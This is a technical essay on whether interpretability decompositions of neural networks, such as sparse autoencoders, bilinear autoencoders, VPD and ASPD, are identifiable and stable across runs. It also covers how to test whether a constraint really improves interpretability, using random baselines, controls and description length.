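The eigenvectors of this product are the planted write directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1). All three k-ranks are two, so their sum is six, the minimum the theorem requires for R = 2. If both mechanisms had doubled in strength, W₂W₁⁻¹ would be twice the identity and every direction would be an eigenvector. The two vectors of strengths would then be parallel, so their k-rank would be one and the sum would be only five.

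A single matrix always has this problem because it is a stack of height one. Each vector of strengths is then a single number, so the strength vectors have k-rank one. The read vectors and the write vectors each have k-rank at most R, so the three k-ranks sum to at most 2R + 1.

Decomposing activations presents a related problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

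Kruskal's theorem also allows more components than dimensions, which superposition requires and the SVD can't provide. If each index runs over n values, no k-rank can exceed n, so the condition can hold for at most 3n/2 − 1 components (*Kruskal's theorem*, 2009). For a bilinear layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the limit is 1,151. Such a layer often has 3,072 hidden units, each one a component, so the theorem wouldn't apply. The decomposition could still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

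The theorem also assumes an exact decomposition, whereas most methods accept some error. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) does refer to a version that tolerates small errors. The theorem's uniqueness guarantee applies to a given array, but two bilinear layers can compute the same function from different arrays, each with its own unique decomposition.

### Two kinds of identifiability in activations

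*Complete or Sparse* has theorems about recovering the variables behind the data. Zhou and Klindt assume that an invertible nonlinear function produces each input from a vector z of n variables, and that the true probability of each label depends on z only through scores that are linear in z. Let n′ be the rank of the matrix that maps z to these scores, and suppose that a network with m neurons has learned the best possible predictions.

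If m is at least n′, the part of the activations that affects the predictions must equal Az for some matrix A, the arbitrary linear map mentioned in the opening section. If m is smaller than n′, the best network generally distorts the variables nonlinearly, so they can't be recovered even up to a linear map. Zhou and Klindt prove that there are two ways to recover the individual variables in the linear case.

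The "complete" result from the opening section applies to networks with as many neurons as variables and small, non-negative activations. Each neuron encodes one variable if the variables are non-negative, the label is drawn first, and each variable is then drawn from an exponential distribution that depends on the label. All labels must be equally common and leave equal uncertainty (entropy) about z, and the activations must have a fixed variance. In simulations, the result held under moderate violations of the equal-entropy and exponential assumptions, but allowing negative variables weakened it substantially.

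The "sparse" result covers labels that depend on the variables through a smaller number of measurements, A\*z. It requires that at most s variables are non-zero at a time and that every 2s columns of A\* are linearly independent (a k-rank of at least 2s). Two different vectors with at most s non-zero entries then always give different measurements. If they gave the same measurements, A\* would map their difference to zero, but the difference has at most 2s non-zero entries, so linear independence rules this out. In the pentagon example the k-rank is two, so s = 1, and two dimensions are enough to recover one active feature but not, in general, two.

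This theorem shows that someone who knows A can recover z from Az, but a sparse autoencoder also has to learn A. When Zhou and Klindt gave their recovery method access to the true variables, it was almost perfect. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse as more became active. So even when the data satisfied the assumptions, identifiability in theory didn't guarantee that an algorithm would find the variables.

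### Bilinear autoencoders with three different constraints

In May 2026, Dooms and colleagues published the most direct comparison of what different constraints recover. They trained the bilinear autoencoders mentioned in the opening section on activations of Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, and used the autoencoders' weights to compare them. The results concern dictionaries for activations, not Qwen's own weights.

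A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which holds the product of every pair of coordinates of an activation vector x, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs x itself. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a symmetric matrix Q_i and an activation z_i = xᵀQ_i x, and the reconstruction is Σ_i z_i Q_i. Since z_i is quadratic in x but linear in the entries of xxᵀ, the autoencoder is a linear map on those entries.

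Qwen's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so xxᵀ has over a million entries. The autoencoder never has to compute them, because the squared error equals

zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴,

where K(i,j) is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of Q_i and Q_j.

#### The sparsity penalty

The penalty encourages each latent to be active on few tokens. An ordinary penalty on the size of activations can fall simply because all the activations shrink. Dooms and colleagues instead use a measure called Hoyer density. If the vector y contains one latent's activations on n tokens, minus an offset that the latent learns, its density is

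(‖y‖₁/‖y‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1),

where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖y‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. Multiplying y by any non-zero number leaves the density unchanged. It is 0 if the latent is active on one token and 1 if it is equally strong on all of them. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), Dooms and Gauderis give about 0.8 as the value for normally distributed activations. With the 8,192 tokens in a training batch, a latent that is equally active on 82 tokens and silent on the others scores 0.09.

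#### Atoms, mixtures and unrestricted forms

The autoencoders differ in which matrices Q_i they allow. All of them build latents from rank-one atoms w_j w_jᵀ:

Q_i = Σ_j C(i,j) w_j w_jᵀ.

In the atomic version, each latent is a single atom. In the composite version, 0.1% of the entries of C are non-zero, which with 8,192 latents and 16,384 atoms gives about 16 atoms per latent on average. The quadratic version puts no limit on C. In the experiments, each atom has two separate vectors, l_j and r_j, so it can have rank two once it is symmetrised.

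Across the even-numbered layers of Qwen, the atomic autoencoders had the highest reconstruction error, the composite ones had less and the quadratic ones had the least. Dooms and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models with about a billion parameters. They interpret this as evidence that activations contain multidimensional structure that single atoms miss. But each version allows everything the previous one does, so some improvement was likely anyway, and its size is more informative than the ranking of the three versions.

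In layer 18, five dimensions captured most of the structure of most composite latents, while the quadratic latents, which had no constraint favouring low rank, nearly all had high rank. The limit on C partly explains the difference, since 16 atoms can span at most 32 of the 1,024 dimensions. But five is well below 32, so the composite latents were simpler than this limit required.

Some composite latents have a clear subject. One is active on "for instance" and "for example" and has the opposite sign on "for" in other contexts, and another is active on references to the United States. Dooms and colleagues consider about a tenth of the latents uninteresting because they are active so widely.

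### Similar subspaces, different latents

Because the autoencoders are linear in xxᵀ, their weights are enough to compare them. Let q_i be the matrix Q_i written out as one long vector, and let M = Σ_i q_i q_iᵀ. This is the map from the products to their reconstruction. For two autoencoders with maps M and M′, the global similarity is

1 − ‖M − M′‖²/(‖M‖² + ‖M′‖²).

It is 1 if both autoencoders reconstruct everything identically and 0 if they have no directions in common. The per-latent similarity pairs latents in the two autoencoders one-to-one, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity (which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently), and then measures how well the paired latents agree.

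Dooms and colleagues varied the strength of the sparsity penalty between 0 and 1. Individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, while global similarity was above 90% for autoencoders with similar sparsity. Individual latents agreed even less between the atomic, composite and quadratic versions, but global similarity remained high.

The significance of this result depends on the score unrelated autoencoders would get. Symmetric matrices of this size have 524,800 independent entries, so two random 8,192-dimensional subspaces would have an average global similarity of about 1.6%. Dooms and colleagues plot a randomly initialised autoencoder as a baseline but don't give its score in the text.

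The baseline matters more than usual because their printed formula contains K where the definition above has M. Taken literally, it would give a score of 1 to any two autoencoders whose latents are perpendicular unit vectors, even if the two had nothing in common. The definition above instead follows their description of the measure as a comparison of subspaces.

Part of the result also follows from gauge freedom. Without a sparsity penalty or a limit on the Q_i, the best possible autoencoder projects the products onto their 8,192 leading principal directions. This normally determines M but not the latents. For example, replacing two perpendicular latents Q₁ and Q₂ of equal length with (Q₁ + Q₂)/√2 and (Q₁ − Q₂)/√2 leaves M unchanged. The cosine similarity between each new latent and either old one is at most 0.71 in absolute value. Two unrestricted autoencoders trained on the same activations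 should therefore learn similar subspaces but possibly very different latents.

The agreement between different versions is harder to explain this way. An atomic autoencoder can't represent every subspace, and it can't mix its latents freely because a mixture of two atoms usually isn't an atom. It still finds nearly the same subspace as the quadratic version, which suggests that the data strongly influences the result.

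These experiments don't show which constraint gives the most understandable latents. Dooms and colleagues say they didn't compare the constraints systematically for this purpose, and they leave ablating the latents in the language model to future work.

### Agreement between random seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their four-layer language model five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the method's starting point. They matched each component in one run to the most similar component in another and averaged these cosine similarities. Unlike the pairing above, this allows several components to have the same best match. They did the same for transcoders, including cross-layer ones, whose features can write to several later layers.

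| What was compared | Average best match between seeds | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD rank-one components | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD components after clustering | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 | – |
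| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 | – |

VPD's components match much better than chance but are far from identical. The score for rank-one components looks low partly because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities between their read vectors and between their write vectors. If both similarities are 0.53, the components' similarity is 0.28.

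The training objective had a large effect on consistency. Transcoders trained on the final output were about as consistent as VPD's vectors or slightly less so, but those trained on each layer's activations were more consistent. VPD is also trained on the final output, so it isn't trained to reproduce activation details that don't affect the output.

Sparse autoencoders trained on activations show a similar lack of agreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its read and write vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders for one layer of Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters, shared 42% of their latents,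 while much larger autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations, shared more latents with each other than those that keep a fixed number of latents active, even at the same level of sparsity. Larger dictionaries reduced this overlap, and longer training increased it. Earlier studies with smaller, L1-trained autoencoders had found that over 90% of latents were shared, so there isn't a single figure for how reproducible sparse autoencoders are.

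### One set of components or many

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. They point out that neural networks learn well partly because many different settings of the weights work, and suggest that there may likewise be a space of equally good components. The analogy isn't conclusive, because their five runs all decomposed one network with fixed weights, and that network could be one of many possible solutions and still have only one good decomposition. But gauge freedom is an independent reason to expect several, and VPD's constraints may not remove all of it.

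Another possibility is that a correct set exists but the methods don't find it. In toy networks with planted mechanisms, SPD recovered the right directions almost perfectly, so similar constraints can be strong enough when the network consists of separate rank-one mechanisms. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between their autoencoders to optimisation, which can stop at different local optima. Agreement increases with longer training, which fits this explanation.

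Comparing the quality of the runs would help to explain why they disagree. If one run had a clearly lower loss than the others, the others hadn't found the best decomposition. If all the runs had the same loss and withstood the same ablations but still disagreed, the constraints would allow more than one decomposition.

Components might also differ between decompositions because a single component is the wrong unit, as in the clock hand example. The results on bilinear autoencoders broadly support this view, but the subspace the autoencoders agree on has 8,192 dimensions, far too many to explain as one object. In a weight decomposition, the sum of all the components is the same in every run because it always equals W. A useful unit would have to be a small group of components whose sum is also the same in every run.

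VPD provides some evidence against this explanation, because clustering the pieces raised the average match only from 0.28 to 0.32. If runs with different seeds had mostly divided the same small mechanisms along different axes, clustering should have restored much of the agreement. However, the clustering may also have differed between runs, since it uses the same uncertain importances and involves random choices.

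The answer may also differ from one component to another. Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups of latents, one with close counterparts in the other run and one with hardly any. An average similarity of 0.5 could come from components that are all roughly similar or from a mix of identical and unrelated ones, and these cases would lead to different conclusions about the network.

### Why stability isn't a test of understanding

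Perfect stability is easy to achieve, but it doesn't show that a model uses the components found. The SVD of a fixed matrix gives the same components every time when its singular values are distinct, yet it found neither of the planted mechanisms at 0 and 45 degrees. Dooms and Gauderis describe a loss that could stabilise bilinear autoencoders in a similar way. It requires the first latent to reconstruct the products as well as possible by itself, then the first two together, and so on. With no other constraints, this would normally force the latents to be the principal components of xxᵀ, in order. The latents could then no longer be mixed, but this wouldn't give any reason to think that the model uses those particular latents.

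Transcoders trained on each layer's activations were the most consistent between seeds, but they also split features the most when more latents were available. Bushnaq and colleagues compared small and large per-layer transcoders, counting two features as a match if their write vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. They found that 57% of the features in the small transcoder had more than one match in the large one, compared with 2.7% for small and large VPD decompositions. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because VPD's write vectors often have no match that close even between runs of the same size.

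A component can be useful without appearing in every run. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and tested how well the description predicted where the latent was active. The description of one latent, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 out of 1, although the latent's nearest counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. But latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average. Similarly, Zhou and Klindt found that more interpretable neurons were more likely to have a close match in a different model. This tendency held for all twelve comparisons of image models and more weakly for language models, but it wasn't statistically significant in recordings from two monkeys.

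How much stability across runs matters depends on the claim. The edit that swapped "np" and "pd" would have worked as well if another run had divided the rest of the network differently. A claim that a network has no component of a certain kind depends much more on which run was examined. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the same layer, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Someone who searched a single run for latents connected with lying and found none could easily have missed one that would have appeared with another seed.

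## Testing whether a constraint improved interpretability

Even if the constraints lead several runs to the same components, those components may not help anyone understand the network. Testing a constraint requires comparing a decomposition that uses it with an otherwise similar one that doesn't, on a measure that the constraint doesn't improve automatically.

### Numbers that improve by construction

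| Constraint | Improves by construction | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total rank | Number of components | Connections per component |
| Limit on each component's rank | Number of read and write vectors per component | Number of components |
| Non-negativity | Amount of cancellation between components | Number of components needed for an exact fit |
| Symmetry | Number of different vectors per component (one instead of two) | Rank, which can double |
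| Sparse connections | Connections per component | Number of components a task needs |
| Sparse use | Active components per input | Connections per component |

Suppose two decompositions of a 768 × 3,072 matrix each give a circuit for the same task. In the first, every component is dense, with 3,072 entries in its read vector and 768 in its write vector, or 3,840 connections. In the second, only 5% of the entries are non-zero, so each component has 192 connections. A circuit of 40 sparse components then has 7,680 connections, the same number as a circuit of two dense components.

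Replacing the 40 components with random ones of the same density would leave the totals equal, so the count doesn't depend on what the components mean. It also doesn't reflect how many components a person would have to study, which is 40 in one case and two in the other. The two dense components might be easier to explain, or they might be mixtures that nobody can describe.

Some constraints also improve measures that don't appear in their objective. For example, requiring components to be used sparsely favours those that are active on few inputs. A component active only on the word "bank" will look coherent to anyone who reads the examples it is active on, even if the network does nothing special with that word.

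### Changing one thing at a time

A decomposition can look simple because it leaves out part of the network's computation. Comparing decompositions at equal fidelity rules this out, which matters most when circuits are scored relative to the replacement rather than the original model. Yan and colleagues, for example, define a circuit's sufficiency as the margin between right and wrong answers with only the circuit in place, divided by the margin of the complete replacement. If the original model has a margin of 4 and a poor replacement has a margin of 2, a circuit with a margin of 1.9 scores 95%, although it preserves less than half of the original margin.

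Their requirement of nearly equal cross-entropy prevents most such cases. But cross-entropy is an average over all kinds of text, so matching the margin on the task as well is safer. For methods that switch components off, the comparison also has to fix which components are off, because VPD's cross-entropy depended on the masks.

Comparing methods at equal fidelity doesn't show which part of a method produced an improvement. That requires refitting the same method with a single constraint removed or changed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give an example using artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated 100-dimensional vectors, each by adding up about 20 of 3,200 planted directions. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these vectors. To match the data, each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per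 input.

When all the planted directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of the three, BatchTopK, keeps an average of 20 latents active per input across a batch, and it matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, which keeps the 20 largest latents for every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's stricter limit. Yet the data didn't quite fit that limit, because the number of planted directions varied from input to input.

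TopK's advantage shrank when some directions were much more common than others, as features are in real text. In that case, all four kinds explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Comparing reconstruction alone would have missed this difference.

Scrambling the factors with a random R changes neither their product nor the fidelity, so it can serve as a control that tests whether any other factorisation would have done as well. The dense factorisations of Yan and colleagues are an example. Since a random R fills in nearly every zero, the scrambled version will always score worse on connections per component. The control is more useful with measures on which the scrambled version could plausibly score better, such as the success of an edit. For a method like VPD, one would also have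 to relearn the importances, because they belong to the old components.

Sparse connections need a further control that places the non-zero entries at random and fits only their values, with a large enough budget to reach the same fidelity. If this version did as well on outside measures, only the number of connections would matter, not which ones were chosen.

Running a method with several random seeds shows how much its score varies by chance. A difference in score between two versions of the method is weak evidence that one is better if two runs of the same version differ by as much.

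### Untrained networks and random directions

An untrained network has learned nothing, so it should score low on a measure of learned mechanisms. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with sparse autoencoders for activations. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three randomised versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. The other two replaced each trained matrix with random weights of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

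Heap and colleagues also included a version of the model they expected to fail. It kept the trained weights, but every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, so no latent could respond consistently to a word.

Heap and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent from examples of text, then judge whether the marked words in other examples had activated the latent. They tested 100 latents per autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, except that the version with random token vectors scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

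Heap and colleagues found that the latents of trained and randomised models differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in randomised models it stayed low, so a typical latent responded to one token or a few. For such a latent, a description like "the word 'bank'" is correct and easy to verify. It may even accurately describe what a random network does, since the network can pass on the identity of its input tokens without having learned anything. The spread over tokens is therefore worth reporting next to any interpretability score, although a latent can be active on many tokens without representing anything abstract.

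Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. The encoder determines when each latent is active, and the decoder holds the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. They froze the decoder directions at random values in one baseline and the encoder directions in another. In a third, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

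On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders. The baselines explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained autoencoders, and scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90. On a test of detecting a given concept from a few latents, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. They scored slightly higher than the trained autoencoders on a test of targeted edits, at 0.73 compared with 0.72.

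None of these baselines is entirely random, because each learns the half that isn't fixed. The third also has more freedom than its name, "Soft-Frozen", suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the 0.8 limit still allows a lot of learning. Even so, the results show that high scores on these four tests aren't evidence that both halves of an autoencoder have learned something meaningful.

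Both studies concern activations. For weights, the corresponding test would be to decompose an untrained network with the same constraints, then label and score its components in the same way. This test matters most for sparse use, because the components are fitted to text, which contains patterns whether or not the network has learned them. Fitting a factorisation to the weights alone avoids that problem, but the problem returns if people label the components by looking at text.

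### Measures outside the objective

The most direct test is to plant known mechanisms in a network and check whether the decomposition recovers them. But researchers tend to plant mechanisms that fit their constraint, as in the toy network that suited APD's strict rank-one limit. A fairer test would also include mechanisms that need two dimensions, read from most of the inputs, or overlap with others.

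The scoring also needs a random baseline. The usual score is the cosine similarity between a planted direction and its nearest match, which rises with the number of candidates. In the experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions would typically include one with a cosine similarity of about 0.35 to any given target. Counting the components that match no planted mechanism is just as important, because a large decomposition can contain every planted mechanism along with many such components.

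Intruder tests, in which a judge picks the odd one out from a component's examples, take less effort and work on real networks. With four real examples and one intruder, random guessing scores 0.20. The test covers only the inputs that activate a component, so a component can score well even if nobody understands what it outputs. The test also favours narrow components, including the single-token ones that random networks produce.

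The score also depends on when a component counts as active. Bushnaq and colleagues use an importance cutoff of 0.1, which they justify by noting that leaving out the components below it raised cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95. They also define a more local measure of activity, ‖u_c‖v_cᵀx, which doesn't use the trained importance predictor. Running the intruder test with both definitions would show how much of a component's coherence comes from its read vector and how much from the predictor.

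Predicting behaviour on new inputs is closer to what people mean by understanding. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes on very long lists, but dense models make such mistakes too, so someone might have predicted them without seeing the circuit. A controlled study would ask some people to predict from the real components, others from scrambled ones and others from only a description of the task. It would also have to count the wrong predictions. Such a study would be slow, and its result would depend on the participants' skill.

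Editing the weights tests a causal claim if one also measures the edit's side effects. A stronger edit usually changes both the target and everything else more, so results at a single edit strength can be misleading. Yan and colleagues therefore compared edits that changed the target by similar amounts, but they measured side effects on only seven prompts, which would miss most kinds of damage. Edits need random baselines as much as descriptions do, because half-random autoencoders did well on the editing test.

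### ASPD and its comparison with VPD

Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), from September 2026, is a useful case because its evaluation combines several of these measures. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, start from the fact that a matrix has many decompositions and use activations to choose among them. Each rank-one component shares an on–off switch with one feature in a dictionary of activations. An encoder reads the residual stream and turns on a small number of features for each token, which turns on the components with the same numbers. The output is

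ŷ = Σ_c g_c(v_cᵀx)u_c,

where g_c is 1 if feature c is on and 0 otherwise. Training reduces two errors at once, the difference between ŷ and Wx and the difference between the residual stream and its reconstruction from the active features. Nothing requires the components to add up to W, so ASPD isn't a weight decomposition in the strict sense.

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD, with a version of VPD that also had to reproduce the matrix's own output, and with a single-matrix transcoder, in which the read vector also determines when a component is active. They decomposed one matrix in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. For each model, they trained every method on 2 billion tokens with the same number of components and a target of 32 active components per token, but they didn't match the methods on fidelity.

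| Method | Intruder score: GPT-2 / Gemma / Qwen | Overlap: GPT-2 / Gemma / Qwen | Edit selectivity relative to random: GPT-2 / Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 / 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 3.1 / 2.7 / 6.7 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.54 / 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 3.0 / 4.3 / 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 / 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.01 / 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.9 / 0.5 / 0.9 |
| VPD with output term | 0.43 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.14 / 0.24 | 0.3 / 0.7 / 1.1 |

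Overlap is the number of distinct tokens that activate both components in a pair, divided by the number that activate at least one, averaged over pairs. A high value means that many components respond to the same tokens. ASPD did much better than VPD on Gemma and Qwen, where VPD's intruder scores were at or near chance.

The intruder scores and the overlap aren't independent evidence. Cao and colleagues took each intruder from another component's examples. If two components are active on many of the same tokens, an example from one may fit the other just as well, in which case the judge can't identify the intruder. VPD's overlap of 0.44 on Gemma could therefore explain part of its intruder score of 0.20.

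For the editing test, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and chose one of its features as a target. They ranked the components by their estimated effect on that feature, subtracted the top 1 to 50 from W, and measured the target's share of the total change across all features. The table shows this share divided by the share when the same number of randomly chosen components is subtracted.

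On Qwen, the target's share was nearly the same for ASPD (0.053) and the transcoder (0.050). Their ratios, 6.7 and 2.5, differ mainly because random edits were less selective with ASPD's components than with the transcoder's. With sets of up to 50 target features, the ratio on Qwen was 11.1 for ASPD, 2.0 for the transcoder and 0.8 for VPD, but the shares for ASPD and the transcoder were again close, at 0.044 and 0.039. Even in the better cases, an average of about 95% of the measured change fell on features outside the target set. A 5% share for one feature is still far above an even split across the dictionary's 36,864 features.

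Cao and colleagues also tested what components write, which the intruder test leaves out. They paired each component with the output feature it affected most, and a judge rated how similar the two were in meaning on a scale from 1 to 3. On Qwen, these pairs scored higher than random pairs by 0.61 for ASPD, 0.64 for the transcoder and 0.17 for VPD.

ASPD clearly beat the transcoder on intruder scores for GPT-2 and Gemma, but it had no advantage in several other results, and the transcoder's edits were better on Gemma. ASPD differs from the transcoder in that it has separate read vectors, reconstructs activations and sometimes reads from a different place to decide which components to use, so the comparison can't show which of these changes helped.

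#### Whether the VPD runs are representative

Cao and colleagues got the low VPD scores by running VPD on single matrices, whereas VPD's own study got its favourable scores by decomposing a whole four-layer model at once. When Cao and colleagues adopted that study's importance cutoff of 0.1, VPD's score on GPT-2 rose from 0.37 to 0.53, level with the transcoder's. It reached only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen, so the cutoff explains much of VPD's low score on the small model but not on the larger ones.

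Cao and colleagues used the same weights for VPD's loss terms in all three models, so more tuning might have helped. But Yan and colleagues also had trouble with the original VPD on a single matrix. Cao and colleagues argue that a training signal from the final output is too indirect in a deep network, because it has to pass back through all the later layers. Adding a signal from the matrix's own output raised VPD's intruder scores only slightly, so the indirect signal can't be the whole explanation.

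#### Adding and removing VPD's constraints

An appendix to the ASPD paper comes closest to testing constraints one at a time. Cao and colleagues took two of VPD's requirements, that the components add up to W and that the model's output survive the removal of unneeded components. They added each to the transcoder and removed each from the version of VPD with the output term. The intruder scores were:

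| Version | GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Transcoder, components must add up to W | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Transcoder, output must survive removals | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| VPD with output term | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Same, without the requirement to add up to W | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Same, without the requirement to survive removals | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

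Whether the removal requirement helped or harmed depended on what it was combined with. It lowered the transcoder's score to about chance on GPT-2 and Qwen, but raised VPD's score on GPT-2 from 0.28 to 0.43. On Qwen, VPD's edits were 1.1 times as selective as a random edit with the requirement and 0.4 times as selective without it.

Cao and colleagues left both requirements out of ASPD because of these results, without testing either one in ASPD itself. The transcoder's removal requirement was also weaker than VPD's, since it used random masks but no adversarial ones. Cao and colleagues still expect that the requirement could make components easier to edit independently and prevent feature splitting. None of their measures would detect splitting, and intruder tests may even score it higher, because a narrow fragment of a feature looks more coherent than the whole.

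#### A circuit known from earlier work

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, counting queries, keys and values separately, and looked for the circuit behind the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues had worked out this circuit in 2022 at the level of attention heads. ASPD produced components that correspond to several of the circuit's steps, such as detecting a repeated name. Removing one query component and one key component from a head greatly weakened its expected attention pattern.

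In a real model, a circuit from earlier research is a reasonable substitute for a planted mechanism. But people who know what to look for can usually find something that resembles the circuit among 442,368 components. The match was also incomplete, because one component responded to tokens that follow any name, but this step of the task depends on a particular name.

### Description length as a common currency

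Rank, sparsity and error have different units, which makes it hard to say whether 40 sparse components are simpler than two dense ones. One can convert all three into bits. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write the cost of describing what a model computes as

L(model) = L(explanation) + L(model | explanation).

The first term is the complexity of the explanation. The second measures how much correction is needed to recover the model from the explanation, so it grows with the error. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the least complex explanation within it, instead of minimising the sum of the two terms.

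The worked example is a linear classifier that turns 64 inputs into scores for two animals and two colours. The code uses 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each element of a wiring diagram, in which boxes stand for matrices and wires connect them.

| Version | Weights | Diagram elements | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dense matrix | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Several matrices, with animals and colours entangled | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
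| Several matrices, with animals and colours separated | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The separated version has a shorter description than the entangled one however many bits each weight and diagram element takes, because it has fewer of both. But at 75 bits or more per diagram element, the dense matrix has the shortest description, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

The same thing happens with the 40 sparse components and two dense ones from the start of this section, which tied at 7,680 connections. At 8 bits per value, the two dense components take 61,440 bits. The 40 sparse components need the same number of bits for their values, plus about 1,100 bits each to specify which 192 of 3,840 possible connections are present, for a total of about 105,000 bits. The sparse circuit's description is therefore 1.7 times as long as the dense one's when positions are included, rather than equal in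 length.

The ranking of two decompositions can also depend on how error is measured. Suppose a matrix is stored as an approximation plus a correction that brings every entry to a fixed precision. If the errors are normally distributed, halving the typical error saves one bit per entry. The GPT-2 factors that Yan and colleagues fitted to the weights alone had a relative error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for those fitted with sample activations, so their corrections would take about 430,000 fewer bits. A code based on errors in the model's predictions could reverse this ranking, because using sample activations improved predictions under tight budgets.

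Gauderis and colleagues separate the number of bits needed to write down a decomposition from the number needed to explain its parts to a person. A shorter decomposition gives a more concise explanation only if the bits it saves exceed any extra bits needed to explain its parts. Researchers can compute the first number once they have chosen a code, but the second depends on what the person already knows.

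They also prove that a shorter decomposition always passes this test if the code gives shorter descriptions to decompositions that are easier to interpret. But if a researcher tries to write such a code by giving shorter descriptions to sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical forms, a sparse decomposition will have a short description partly because the researcher decided in advance that sparsity is interpretable. Description length is then another target metric. It is more informative when it ranks decompositions the same way under several reasonable codes, as it does for the separated and entangled versions of the classifier.

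### A protocol for testing a constraint

The results with VPD's removal requirement are a reason to test constraints in combination. Four constraints, such as rank one per component, non-negativity, sparse connections and sparse use, can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. Five seeds for each make 80 fits, which is practical for a small model. With every constraint off, the factorisation is arbitrary, so randomly scrambled factors can be used for that combination. The effect of one constraint is the average difference in interpretability over the eight pairs of combinations that differ only in that constraint. If the difference is positive in some pairs and negative in others, the pattern of differences matters more than the average.

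Each version of the decomposition should reach the same fidelity, on general text and on the tasks in question, with the same rule for what to remove. It is better to compare versions at several levels of fidelity, since a version may do well at one level and badly at another. Some versions won't reach the required fidelity, and leaving them out would make the constraint that caused the failure look better than it is.

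Before seeing any results, researchers should choose the outside measures, the cutoff for calling a component active, the edits to attempt, the text for measuring side effects, and which measure will decide if the others disagree. They also need to test enough components to detect the difference they expect. With 200 components per method, Cao and colleagues had a margin of error of 0.02 to 0.04 on each intruder score, so a difference of 0.03 between two methods would usually be too small to detect.

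An untrained network with the same architecture should go through the same procedure. If sparse use raises the intruder score from 0.40 to 0.60 in the trained network and from 0.35 to 0.55 in the untrained one, the gain is 0.20 in both, so it is not evidence that the constraint revealed anything the network learned. If the untrained score instead stays at 0.35, the gain depends on training, and the next check is whether edits also improve.

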